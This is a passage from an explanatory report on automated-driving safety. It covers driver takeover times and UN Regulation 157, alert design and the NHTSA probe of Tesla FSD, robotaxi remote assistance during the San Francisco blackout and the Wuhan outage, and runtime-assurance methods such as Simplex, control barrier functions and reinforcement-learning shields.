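Some cars on the road give much less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, also from 2025, tested two real cars at the limits of what their steering could handle. In three scenarios that made the first car leave its lane, it issued its takeover request 0.56 s beforehand on average, when it was 0.2 m from the line. The second car gave 0.47 s of warning, at 0.36 m from the line. In the Gold and Bengler study, drivers needed at least 0.7 s on average just to look at the road, so a distracted driver would still have been looking down when the car crossed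 the line.

Triggering the same alert slightly further from the line would not be enough. The first car moved sideways at about 0.36 m/s, so to give the driver 2.72 s, the average reaction time that the study cites, the warning would have to start almost 1 m from the line. But a car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has only 0.85 m on each side. To warn in time, the car would have to react to the cause of the drift, such as too tight a bend or fading markings, before the drift starts.

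### Why an average cannot set the time budget

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* also says that researchers generally regard the 2.72 s average as the minimum time a driver needs to take over safely. Using this average as a design rule would be a serious mistake, because many drivers take longer. Eriksson and colleagues likewise object that designing for the average driver excludes a large part of the population, because the distribution of reaction times has a long tail.

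The size of the tail depends on the shape of the distribution. Nobody can respond in less than zero seconds, but some people take very long, so a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a reasonable first guess. If T is the takeover time and B the budget, the share of drivers who are too late is

P(T > B) = 1 − Φ((ln B − μ)/σ)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln T. In a made-up example where takeover times average 3 s with a standard deviation of 2 s, μ is about 0.91 and σ is about 0.61.

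| Time budget | Distance at 30 m/s | Drivers who are too late |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 90 m | 38% |
| 5 s | 150 m | 13% |
| 7 s | 210 m | 4.5% |
| 10 s | 300 m | 1.1% |

Under the log-normal distribution, about 110 drivers in 10,000 need more than 10 s. Under a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation, only about 2 do. An experiment with 30 participants can hardly distinguish the two curves, because under either one it probably won't include any driver who needs more than 10 s. Such an experiment can compare two alerts, but it provides little information about the slowest drivers, who matter most for the time budget.

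The table probably understates how many drivers are late at long budgets, because it uses the same distribution for every budget. Eriksson and Stanton's results suggest that drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. Some drivers also won't respond at all because they are asleep or ill. If 0.5% of drivers don't respond, increasing the budget from 10 s to 20 s reduces the share who are late from 1.6% to about 0.5%, but a longer budget can't reduce it further.

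### The ten-second rule in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. The first version, in force since 2021, limited them to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes. The regulation calls the takeover request a transition demand and sets out what must happen after the system issues one:

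1. If the system knows about an event in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough to stop the car before that point if the driver does nothing. If the event is unplanned, it must issue the demand when it detects the event.
2. The demand must include a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. It must become more insistent after 4 s at the latest, and from then on it must include vibration while the car is moving.
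3. The system keeps driving while it waits for the driver.
4. If the driver doesn't take over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally means braking gently to a stop with the hazard lights on. It may not start this until 10 s after the demand began, unless the system or the vehicle has a severe failure.

The car must also check that the driver is in the seat, belted, and available to respond. If the driver seems unavailable and doesn't react to a warning, the system must issue a transition demand.

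Ten seconds at 30 m/s is 300 m. The gentle braking that follows normally stays within 4 m/s², which adds 30²/(2 × 4) ≈ 113 m. A car whose driver never responds travels about 413 m from the start of the demand to a standstill. The distance is about 200 m at 60 km/h, the original limit, and about 525 m at 130 km/h.

A car can start warning the driver half a kilometre before the end of a motorway, because that is on the map, but it can't warn that early about a fog bank that its cameras detect at 60 m. In that case the regulation leaves the automation in control, and it has to slow down or brake in an emergency while the driver is still looking up. The ten-second rule therefore assumes that a system can drive safely for at least 10 s after detecting that it is about to reach its limits. This is plausible when a lane is about to end, but not when dense fog has blinded all the sensors, and giving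 the driver more time wouldn't help then.

### What an alert can convey

An alert can indicate which mode is active, how confident the system is, why the driver needs to take over, or what to do. Each kind of information helps with a different part of the handover.

| Information | Example | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | "You are driving" | Clears up who is in control | Contains nothing about the hazard |
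| Confidence | A bar that shrinks as the lane markings fade | Lets the driver prepare before any request | Misleads if the system is confidently wrong |
| Reason | "Fog ahead" | Directs the driver's attention | Takes time to say and understand |
| Required action | "Brake" | Is the quickest to follow | Is dangerous if the system has misjudged the scene |

A driver who is looking at a tablet may miss a light but can still notice a sound or a vibration in the seat. Light is better for showing a lasting state, such as the current mode, because a continuous sound would soon become unbearable. Wiehr and colleagues mention that a large visual warning may block the view of the road.

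A staged warning gives the driver a mild signal first and a request to take over later. In one experiment that Wiehr and colleagues describe, a sound played before the request made people look at the road more and put down their other task earlier. Staging requires the system to predict the problem in advance, so it suits roadworks marked on a map better than sudden glare.

In 2013, Tove Helldin and colleagues tested a continuous display of confidence. They put 59 drivers in a simulated automated car in snow and showed some of them how well the car could cope at each moment. Those drivers took over faster than the others when they had to. They also trusted the car less and spent more time looking away from the road. The researchers considered this a good result because the drivers could do other things without being less safe.

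That is fair as long as the display is right. But drivers who watch a confidence bar instead of the road depend on the bar being right, and networks often give wrong answers with high confidence on unfamiliar images. If the bar stays full as the car approaches a hidden lorry, these drivers may be worse off than drivers who had no display and kept watching the road. A trial in which the displayed confidence falls whenever the car is about to fail can't reveal this problem.

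Explaining a car's actions to its driver has had mixed results. Jeamin Koo and colleagues (2015) tested messages with 64 participants in a simulated car that braked by itself. Messages about what the car was doing, such as "car is braking", led to poor driving. People preferred messages about the reason, such as "obstacle ahead", and drove better with them. Giving both kinds of message produced the safest driving but made people feel worse. In a study of 32 people, Na Du and colleagues (2019) found that explanations given before the car acted increased trust, but they found no difference in anxiety or mental workload.

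Wiehr and colleagues compared four kinds of handover with 23 people aged 21 to 29, who played a number game on a tablet while a simulated car approached a construction zone. A beep 15 s before the zone told them to take over. They heard the beep alone, the beep with an advance notice 15 s before it, the beep followed by a spoken explanation, or an advance notice with an explanation and then the beep. Participants preferred advance notice and explanations to the beep alone.

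A preference doesn't show that they drove more safely, and the conditions also differed in how much time people had. One sample explanation, about a car ahead that was changing lanes erratically, is 35 words long in English and takes 14 s to say at an ordinary speed of 150 words a minute. A driver who heard it after the beep and waited for it to finish would have had about one second left to take over. With an advance notice, the same message fits into the 15 s before the beep.

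False alarms limit all these designs, and a detector that misses fewer problems can leave people less protected if it also raises more false alarms. In laboratory experiments that James Bliss and colleagues published in 1995, most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were genuine. If drivers did the same, a detector that catches 80% of problems, and whose alerts are genuine 60% of the time, would lead to a response in 0.80 × 0.60 = 48% of problems. If engineers made it more sensitive, so that it caught 95% of problems but only 20% of its alerts were genuine, drivers would respond to 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of problems.

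Real drivers may do better than this, because they can often check an alert by looking out of the windscreen. In fog or glare, though, they may see an empty road and conclude that the alert was false. A mild first alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers will learn to ignore it too if it is nearly always wrong.

### Sharing the wheel instead of handing it over

In this section so far, either the car or the person has been driving, which researchers call traded control. In shared control, both work on the same task at the same time. In one version, haptic shared control, a motor applies a force to the steering wheel that the driver can feel and either follow or resist. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink debated shared and traded control in front of their students for ten years, and they present the arguments for each in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022).

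Suppose that holding the car in a bend takes a torque of 3 newton-metres (N·m) at the steering wheel. Under traded control, the automation supplies all of it until it disengages, and the driver must then supply 3 N·m at once. Under shared control, the system can reduce its contribution over 10 s as its estimate of the lane's position becomes less certain. The driver's share then grows by 0.3 N·m each second, and the driver can feel through the wheel that more torque is needed, without a separate message.

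In haptic shared control, the driver feels the car's action through the same wheel that steers it, which gives early evidence of an error. If the software mistakes a repair seam in the road for a lane marking, the wheel pulls the wrong way and the driver can hold the wheel steady. In the airliner at Nagoya, by contrast, the pilot's column moved the elevator while the autopilot moved the rest of the tailplane. The main purpose of haptic shared control is to prevent sudden surprises, since its supporters, as de Winter and colleagues explain, don't expect it to make people much better at steering.

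Shared control avoids the long takeover by requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. A driver who is asleep or reading will not notice that the force is fading, and the car will drift out of the bend. People who bought an automated car in order to read will therefore see little benefit in shared control. It may also fail to keep drivers alert if the automation does nearly all the work and their hands just rest on the wheel.

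Another argument for it is that drivers stay in practice, but there is little evidence that automation erodes driving skill. De Winter and colleagues point out that a proper test would need one group to use automation for a long time and another to avoid it. In a 1958 experiment that they cite, people who had learned to keep a model plane level and pointed straight ahead performed worse in their first 15 minutes after a break of one to two years. A driver asked to take over would not have 15 minutes to practise, but controlling a model plane is very different from driving a car.

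The three conclude that traded control works better in simple environments and shared control in moderately complex ones. This seems sensible, although few experiments have compared the two directly. On a clear motorway, software can steer for hours without help, so a person holding the wheel adds little. On a road with worn markings and roadworks, the car may need small corrections every few minutes, which is too often for a ten-second handover each time.

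Carmakers can also split the handover into two stages. Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested this in *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, with 32 drivers and a comparison group of 16. When the car reached a limit, it kept steering and the driver had to monitor it, either by eye alone or also with hands on the wheel. In principle this gives people time to understand the traffic before they have to steer. It only makes sense if the partial automation can still cope with whatever caused the takeover request, which a camera-based system in dense fog probably can't.

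### Tesla's alerts in fog, glare and dust

The NHTSA investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) concerns an earlier question, whether the driver gets a usable alert at all. NHTSA opened it on 17 October 2024 as preliminary evaluation PE24031. The agency had four reports of Teslas that crashed with FSD engaged after entering sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian.

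By 18 March 2026, the count had reached nine crashes, and NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the alert came just before impact or not at all. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so an alert would have been the driver's only sign from the car that something was there.

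Tesla started to develop an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which implies that it would probably have made no difference in the other six. Tesla told investigators that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, so the true number may be higher. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

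Tesla says FSD is a Level 2 system that requires a fully attentive driver at all times, according to NHTSA's separate investigation of traffic violations. On this view there is no time budget, because the driver is supposed to see the fog and respond without being asked. An alert is an additional safeguard. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, noted in an email to Tesla that its manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and asked how the company reconciled this with its public statements.

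The information request of 2 July 2026 lists 15 such statements. In one post, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". When a user asked whether he could text while using it, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that this depended on the surrounding traffic. NHTSA asks whether Tesla considers such statements accurate and whether they imply more capability than the system has. A driver who believes them has a reason to look away, and would then need several seconds to take over, which a Level 2 design doesn't provide.

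Several of the 24 requests in the letter concern the alert. A 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks for the reasons and any tests of the effect on drivers. A silent yellow message reaches only people looking at the screen, and research on takeovers consistently supports using sound or vibration. Tesla may still have had a defensible reason for the change, such as too many needless alarms. NHTSA also asks what Tesla did to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, what it gave up in exchange, and how quickly drivers react when they must intervene.

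Another request concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021, and NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to the limitations of a camera-only system. The letter doesn't describe the document's contents, so the title is only suggestive.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the individual crashes, the design of the alerts, the false detections and the radar document. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California on 13 October, reported that the investigation was still open. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators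 had not confirmed that FSD was on.

In its documents, NHTSA raises concerns and questions but does not conclude that the cars have a defect. The public may never see some of the most useful evidence. When Land Line published *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the investigation's page had 55 documents, and nearly all were either completely redacted or requests from Tesla for redaction.

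## What happens when the fallback is a remote operator or a stop?

A robotaxi has no driver who can take the wheel within seconds when its software can't decide what to do. Instead, someone in an office can answer a query from its software or, at a few companies, move the car remotely. A roadside crew can also drive out and fetch it. All of this takes time, and the car often just stops until help arrives.

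### Advice, remote driving and roadside crews

In remote assistance, a person gives advice, but the onboard software drives the car. For example, when a Motional car encounters an unusual traffic control at a pick-up point, it stops and sends a remote agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another path. The software then checks the surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it finds no danger. If that doesn't resolve the problem, Motional can send a crew.

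Motional and Aurora were among seven companies that answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Aurora's driverless trucks should pull safely off the freeway if no remote agent responds (Aurora, 2026). Tesla's staff can drive a robotaxi remotely, but only as a last resort and at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it onto the shoulder of a fast road, but by February 2026 the company had used it only in training.

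*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares replies from seven companies. Average one-way signal delays ranged from about 100 to at least 300 ms, and the report found no federal standard for them. At 10 mph, a car covers about 1.3 m in 300 ms, which matters when someone is steering it remotely but hardly matters when the car is stopped and waiting for a yes or no. In that case, the important delay is the wait for a free agent, and the companies disclosed much less about it. Waymo told Markey only that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their agents intervene.

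Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 cars. The 70 include a team that handles collisions and emergency services, so fewer may be free to answer routine questions.

The companies also assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because of a case the NTSB investigated, in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an agent gave the car incorrect information. Software can refuse a path that would hit a cyclist it has detected, but it is less able to check an agent's answer to a question it couldn't answer itself.

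### When is a stop a safe state?

A stopped car has reached a minimal risk condition only if it has stopped somewhere safe. If a robotaxi stops in its lane in dense fog, the next driver may see it too late to avoid a crash, as with the stationary lorry in the earlier example.

On a slow city street a collision is less likely, and the main danger is that the car blocks the way for too long. A ten-second pause at a junction is normal, but a ten-minute one can hold up an ambulance. The problem predates the blackout. City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) describes unexpected stops of minutes to hours by cars from Cruise, a robotaxi company that later closed. City officials pointed out that making eye contact with a human driver, gesturing or speaking to them works much faster than calling a remote agent.

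In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith wants SAE International to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Without such a standard, a company can describe almost any standstill as a minimal risk condition. Smith also says a car is arguably Level 3 if it waits for remote help by pausing in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't. This argument has some force because a Level 4 system is supposed to provide its own fallback.

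### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, however, a car requested confirmation from a remote agent that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution when it had far fewer cars.

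Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark, and the cars cope for several hours |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts to recall cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the effort to park or recall cars |
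| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops, an average of nearly two per car, that lasted at least 120 s and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later confused stops with cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled.

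Waymo emphasises that more than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and that some had ordinary causes such as congestion. But in that percentage, a two-minute stop counts the same as a fifty-minute one. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that in January the company had withheld even the number of stops as a trade secret. Waymo reversed that decision three weeks later.

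The city's evidence gives a better idea of the harm. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, which fits Waymo's figure of just under 4%. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

The blackout increased demand for every kind of human help at once, and other help lines were overloaded too. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold (KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). One passenger in a stationary car tried customer support for about three minutes, gave up and walked, according to Fortune (2025).

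In Fortune, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called it an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble, which on Waymo's timeline would have been almost an hour earlier. I don't think management and software can be fully separated here, because the confirmation check was part of the cars' design and created work for staff in a situation the cars could usually handle themselves.

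Koopman was more worried about an earthquake, and said in the Cyprus Mail that regulators should demand proof that companies can cope with one. In the same article, Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to NHTSA, called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup for catastrophic failures. Both want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size.

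Before Waymo published its account, Smith considered three possible explanations: the mobile network had failed, the software had rejected all the advice it received, or Waymo had managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's description of a backlog suggests the queue was the problem, but doesn't show whether the company had too few agents or used them poorly. Waymo later told the city that it had introduced a form of triage, so the order in which agents answered requests was probably part of the problem. Smith had noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Answering requests in order of arrival can then waste an agent's time, because a blocked car can't move until the car blocking it does.

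Waymo also set up an internal alert for sudden rises in cars' requests to remote agents about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars in a marked region no longer need to contact an agent at a dark junction, its director of product management said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

This is a sensible fix, since the cars had already crossed thousands of dark signals. But it removes a human check at junctions where pedestrians and police officers may be improvising, and a mistake in the regional message could affect every car in the region. It also deals only with power cuts. After an earthquake, the cars would need guidance about rubble and damaged roads, which a message about traffic lights wouldn't provide.

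### Why a shared shift overwhelms the staff

A company can manage with few agents as long as its cars need help for unrelated reasons. In a hypothetical fleet of 6,000 robotaxis, each car sends one request an hour at a random time, so the fleet averages 100 requests a minute. If the requests are independent, the number per minute follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average, here 10.

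Suppose the company has 70 operators and each request takes 30 s. They can handle 140 requests a minute, which is four standard deviations above the average number of requests. Demand exceeds that in fewer than one of every 10,000 minutes, and the operators soon catch up. On an ordinary day they are busy only 71% of the time, so the company might conclude it has too many operators.

In a blackout, the requests are no longer independent, because many cars meet the same unfamiliar condition at once. Suppose the rate doubles to 200 a minute and stays there:

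1. The queue grows by 200 − 140 = 60 requests a minute.
2. After 5 minutes, 300 requests are waiting. A new one waits 300/140 ≈ 2.1 minutes, so a car that stands still for that long already exceeds California's 120 s threshold.
3. After 30 minutes, 1,800 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 1,800/140 ≈ 13 minutes.
4. If the rate then falls back to 100 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 40 a minute and takes another 45 minutes to clear.

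This slightly exaggerates the speed of the collapse, because a waiting car doesn't send further requests. With 6,000 cars, about 1,140 would be waiting after 30 minutes. The queue would eventually level off at 1,800 cars, or 30% of the fleet, because the 4,200 still moving would send 140 requests a minute, exactly what the operators can handle. In a real city, stationary robotaxis would also obstruct others, which might then send requests too.

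Thirty more operators would be enough for 200 requests a minute. But if every car sent a request every five minutes, the company would need 600 operators, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Better software may make the problem worse. Waymo told Markey that its cars need help less and less often per mile and that it will adjust its staffing accordingly. If it cuts staff in line with the everyday rate, it will have fewer people available when conditions change for many cars at once.

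It is cheaper to reduce the number of questions cars send to remote agents, as Waymo did, or the number of cars. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, said in its letter to Markey that it monitors in real time how busy its agents are and can make fewer robotaxis available. That prevents new trips, but the cars already on the road still have to finish theirs or find somewhere to park. The remaining option is to have the car leave the traffic lane before it waits for an answer, so that waiting is harmless, though in a jam it may have nowhere to go.

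### Wuhan, March 2026

More operators would probably not have prevented the stoppage in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when more than 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped around the city. Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*.

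One passenger's screen displayed a message that the driving system had malfunctioned and staff should arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. The passenger pressed the SOS button, was told that staff were on their way, and eventually opened the door and got out. Others were too afraid to leave their cars. In a breakdown, Waymo tells passengers to stay seated with their belts on but lets them get out if they choose. Staying in the car and getting out are both dangerous when it has stopped in the middle lane of a fast road.

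Police reported no injuries. CarExpert's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* reports that at least three road accidents were linked to the stoppage, which lasted about two hours, and that emergency systems inside the cars didn't work properly.

The police attributed the stoppage to a "system malfunction", and Apollo Go cited "network issues". Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suspected that a fault in cloud communication or in the software had triggered a "safe stop" function. *China suspends robotaxi permits after Baidu Apollo Go outage in Wuhan* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the authorities had still not confirmed a cause four weeks later.

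If the analysts are right, the cars behaved as designed, but the design dealt with only one car at a time. In San Francisco, cars got stuck individually as they reached dark junctions, and most could continue once a remote operator answered. In Wuhan, a shared fault seems to have disabled many cars together, so recovery may have been limited by how many people could reach them. If 20 crews each needed half an hour per car, they could clear 40 cars an hour, and the passenger in the last of 100 cars would wait about two and a half hours, not the five minutes shown on the screen.

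### What regulators now require

China responded by halting new permits for Level 4 vehicles. According to Alvarez, companies can't add cars to their fleets, start new trials or expand to new cities during the halt. This limits how many cars a future fault could stop, but it doesn't affect the cars already in service.

California's rules are more specific. Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can electronically order an area closed to driverless cars, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. CDLLife, a trucking news site, reports that companies must also provide access to a manual override, and that the DMV can restrict a company's fleet size when public safety requires it. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July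 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

The 30 s rule directly addresses the 53-minute wait, but a company could comply and still have a long queue of stationary cars, because answering a firefighter's call doesn't clear the requests coming from the cars. The DMV's power to limit fleet size could do more if the agency uses it before a crisis and ties the limit to the number of requests a company can handle.

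The state's other regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, took a narrower view. San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion plans, citing the San Francisco blackout as evidence that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. In *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), commission staff ruled that this was not a valid ground for protest because the DMV is responsible for safe driving on public roads. Staff had asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its response teams, operational measures and messages to riders, which is much weaker evidence than the proof of earthquake readiness that Koopman wanted. The commission approved the expansion on 14 August.

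Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a federal bill on the location and qualifications of remote agents, signal delay and reporting. The announcement doesn't mention how many requests a company must be able to handle at once, although Waymo reached its limit on this in San Francisco.

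## Can a simple safety controller keep a learned one within limits?

Remote help takes seconds at best, so it can't stop a car from hitting something two seconds ahead. An onboard program can react in a fraction of a second. If it only has to prevent the crash, it can be simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. Runtime assurance relies on such a program as its trusted component.

Testing alone can't provide the same assurance. In commercial aviation, an "extremely improbable" failure occurs at most once in a billion flight hours (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). One aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 114,000 years to log that many hours, and testing would have to start again if its neural network were retrained. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends runtime enforcement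 alongside tests and proofs, because realistic learned systems can't yet be completely verified.

### Sha's Simplex architecture

"Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, gives the example of a program that sorts lists. A fast, complicated routine sorts the list, and a checker tests the result. If the result is wrong, a slow but verified routine sorts the list again. The user always gets a correct list, however faulty the fast routine is. According to Foo's slides on the paper, which share its title, Sha found that reliability depends less on having diverse components than on having a simple, reliable core for the critical functions.

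A car can't repeat a manoeuvre after a crash, so the check has to come before the action. Sha's Simplex architecture contains an untrusted controller, a trusted backup controller and a decision module that chooses between them. Engineers certify the backup and the decision module in advance, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes, but not the untrusted controller. In one common version, each time step goes as follows:

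1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. It checks whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe from there.
4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes over immediately, from a state that passed the same check one step earlier.

A vehicle that starts in a recoverable state therefore always stays in one, whatever the untrusted controller proposes. The guarantee requires a correct prediction of the next state, a correct description of the recoverable states and a backup controller that works in all of them. Because the proof doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works, developers can replace a neural network with a larger one without repeating it.

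Hobbs and colleagues nevertheless warn that runtime assurance still requires some confidence in the main controller. Suppose the controller proposes a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours, and the decision module misses one in 10,000 of these commands. One then gets through every 10 million hours. If a shift in operating conditions makes dangerous commands a hundred times as frequent, one gets through every 100,000 hours, even if the decision module works as well as before.

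### The last moment to brake

A vehicle may have broken no rule yet and still be beyond rescue. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. The decision module therefore needs to know whether the car can still stop. If d is the distance to an obstacle, v the car's speed and a the braking that the engineers assume, then

h = d − v²/(2a)

is the distance that would be left over if the car braked fully from now on. The formula leaves out reaction time. As long as h is zero or more, the car can stop in time. At 30 m/s and 6 m/s², v²/(2a) is 75 m, so the backup must take over when the obstacle is 75 m away. A computer that checks ten times a second lets the car travel 3 m between checks, which is why the decision module has to look one step ahead or add a buffer.

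A car that brakes in a straight line has a simple formula for its safe region, but most machines don't. Reachability analysis is a more general method. It calculates every state that a system could reach, given where it starts and which disturbances the engineers allow for. If the system starts somewhere in a set A, follows its backup controller and meets any disturbances from a set W, the reachable set at time t is

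R(t; A) = {all states possible at time t, for any start in A and any disturbances in W}

If this set never touches an obstacle before the vehicle comes to a safe standstill, the backup will work under every condition in W. For example, a car travelling at 29 to 31 m/s and braking at 5 to 6 m/s² could need anywhere from 70 to 96 m to stop. A single simulation with the middle values gives 82 m, which would look safe with an obstacle at 90 m, even though the car could hit it.

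Calculating these sets exactly often takes too much computation. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for position and speed, but a trillion for six variables. Engineers therefore often calculate a larger set that is certain to contain the real one. This is the safer way to be wrong, but the larger set can include collisions that could never happen, so the safety controller sometimes intervenes when it doesn't need to.

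The vehicle can also simulate its backup manoeuvre at every step, rather than look up a region that engineers calculated in advance. This copes better with a changing environment, although the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it goes. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that doesn't need a proof for the backup controller either. The system checks each new backup plan during operation and, if a plan fails, uses the last one that passed. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft provably avoided collisions with each other even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally issued unsafe commands. Safety then depends on the check rather than on the backup controller, and the check still needs a correct model of how the aircraft fly.

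### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function can replace the abrupt switch with a filter that, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains, changes the proposed command only as much as safety requires. The function h is positive inside the safe region and zero on its edge, and the filter enforces

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. A simple choice is α(h) = γh, with a constant γ > 0. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Closer to the edge it must fall more slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all. With this choice of α, h at time t is at least h(0)·e^(−γt), which never drops below zero.

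In the braking example, let b be the car's actual deceleration. Differentiating h gives

dh/dt = −v + v·b/a = −v(1 − b/a)

and the condition becomes

b ≥ a(1 − γh/v)

The filter applies this much braking, or more if the main controller commands it. The table compares the least braking that the filter and a Simplex switch allow at each distance for a car still travelling at 30 m/s.

| Distance to the obstacle | Filter with γ = 0.5 per second | Filter with γ = 2 per second | Simplex switch |
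|---|---|---|---|
| 135 m | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 120 m | 1.5 m/s² | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 105 m | 3 m/s² | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 90 m | 4.5 m/s² | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 80 m | 5.5 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 75 m | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

The guarantee holds from any starting state in the safe region, as long as some available command always satisfies the condition. In this example, full braking always does, because b = a makes dh/dt zero. The engineers must know the dynamics well enough to calculate dh/dt, and the filter must receive the current state. Finding a suitable h is usually the hardest part for a complex machine.

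These requirements are realistic in the Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that Hobbs and colleagues describe. Outside users upload code to control its small robots, and a barrier filter prevents collisions, so the staff don't have to verify every program. Cameras track the robots, and a very simple model of their motion is enough for the proof, but neither is true on a public road.

### Shields for reinforcement learning

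Developers who train an agent by reinforcement learning can discourage dangerous actions by subtracting points for them, but a shield blocks those actions, both in training and in use. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described how to derive a shield from a written safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

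For example, suppose a warehouse robot uses one unit of charge per step, and the shield requires it to keep enough charge to get back to the charger. The robot has 10 units and is 8 steps away. It may take one more step away, after which it has 9 units and is 9 steps from the charger. The shield blocks another step in that direction, since the robot would then have 8 units and need 10. As long as the model is right, the robot never runs out of charge, no matter how bad its learned policy is.

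A soft new carpet that doubled the energy needed for each step would strand this robot halfway back, even though the shield had applied its rule correctly.

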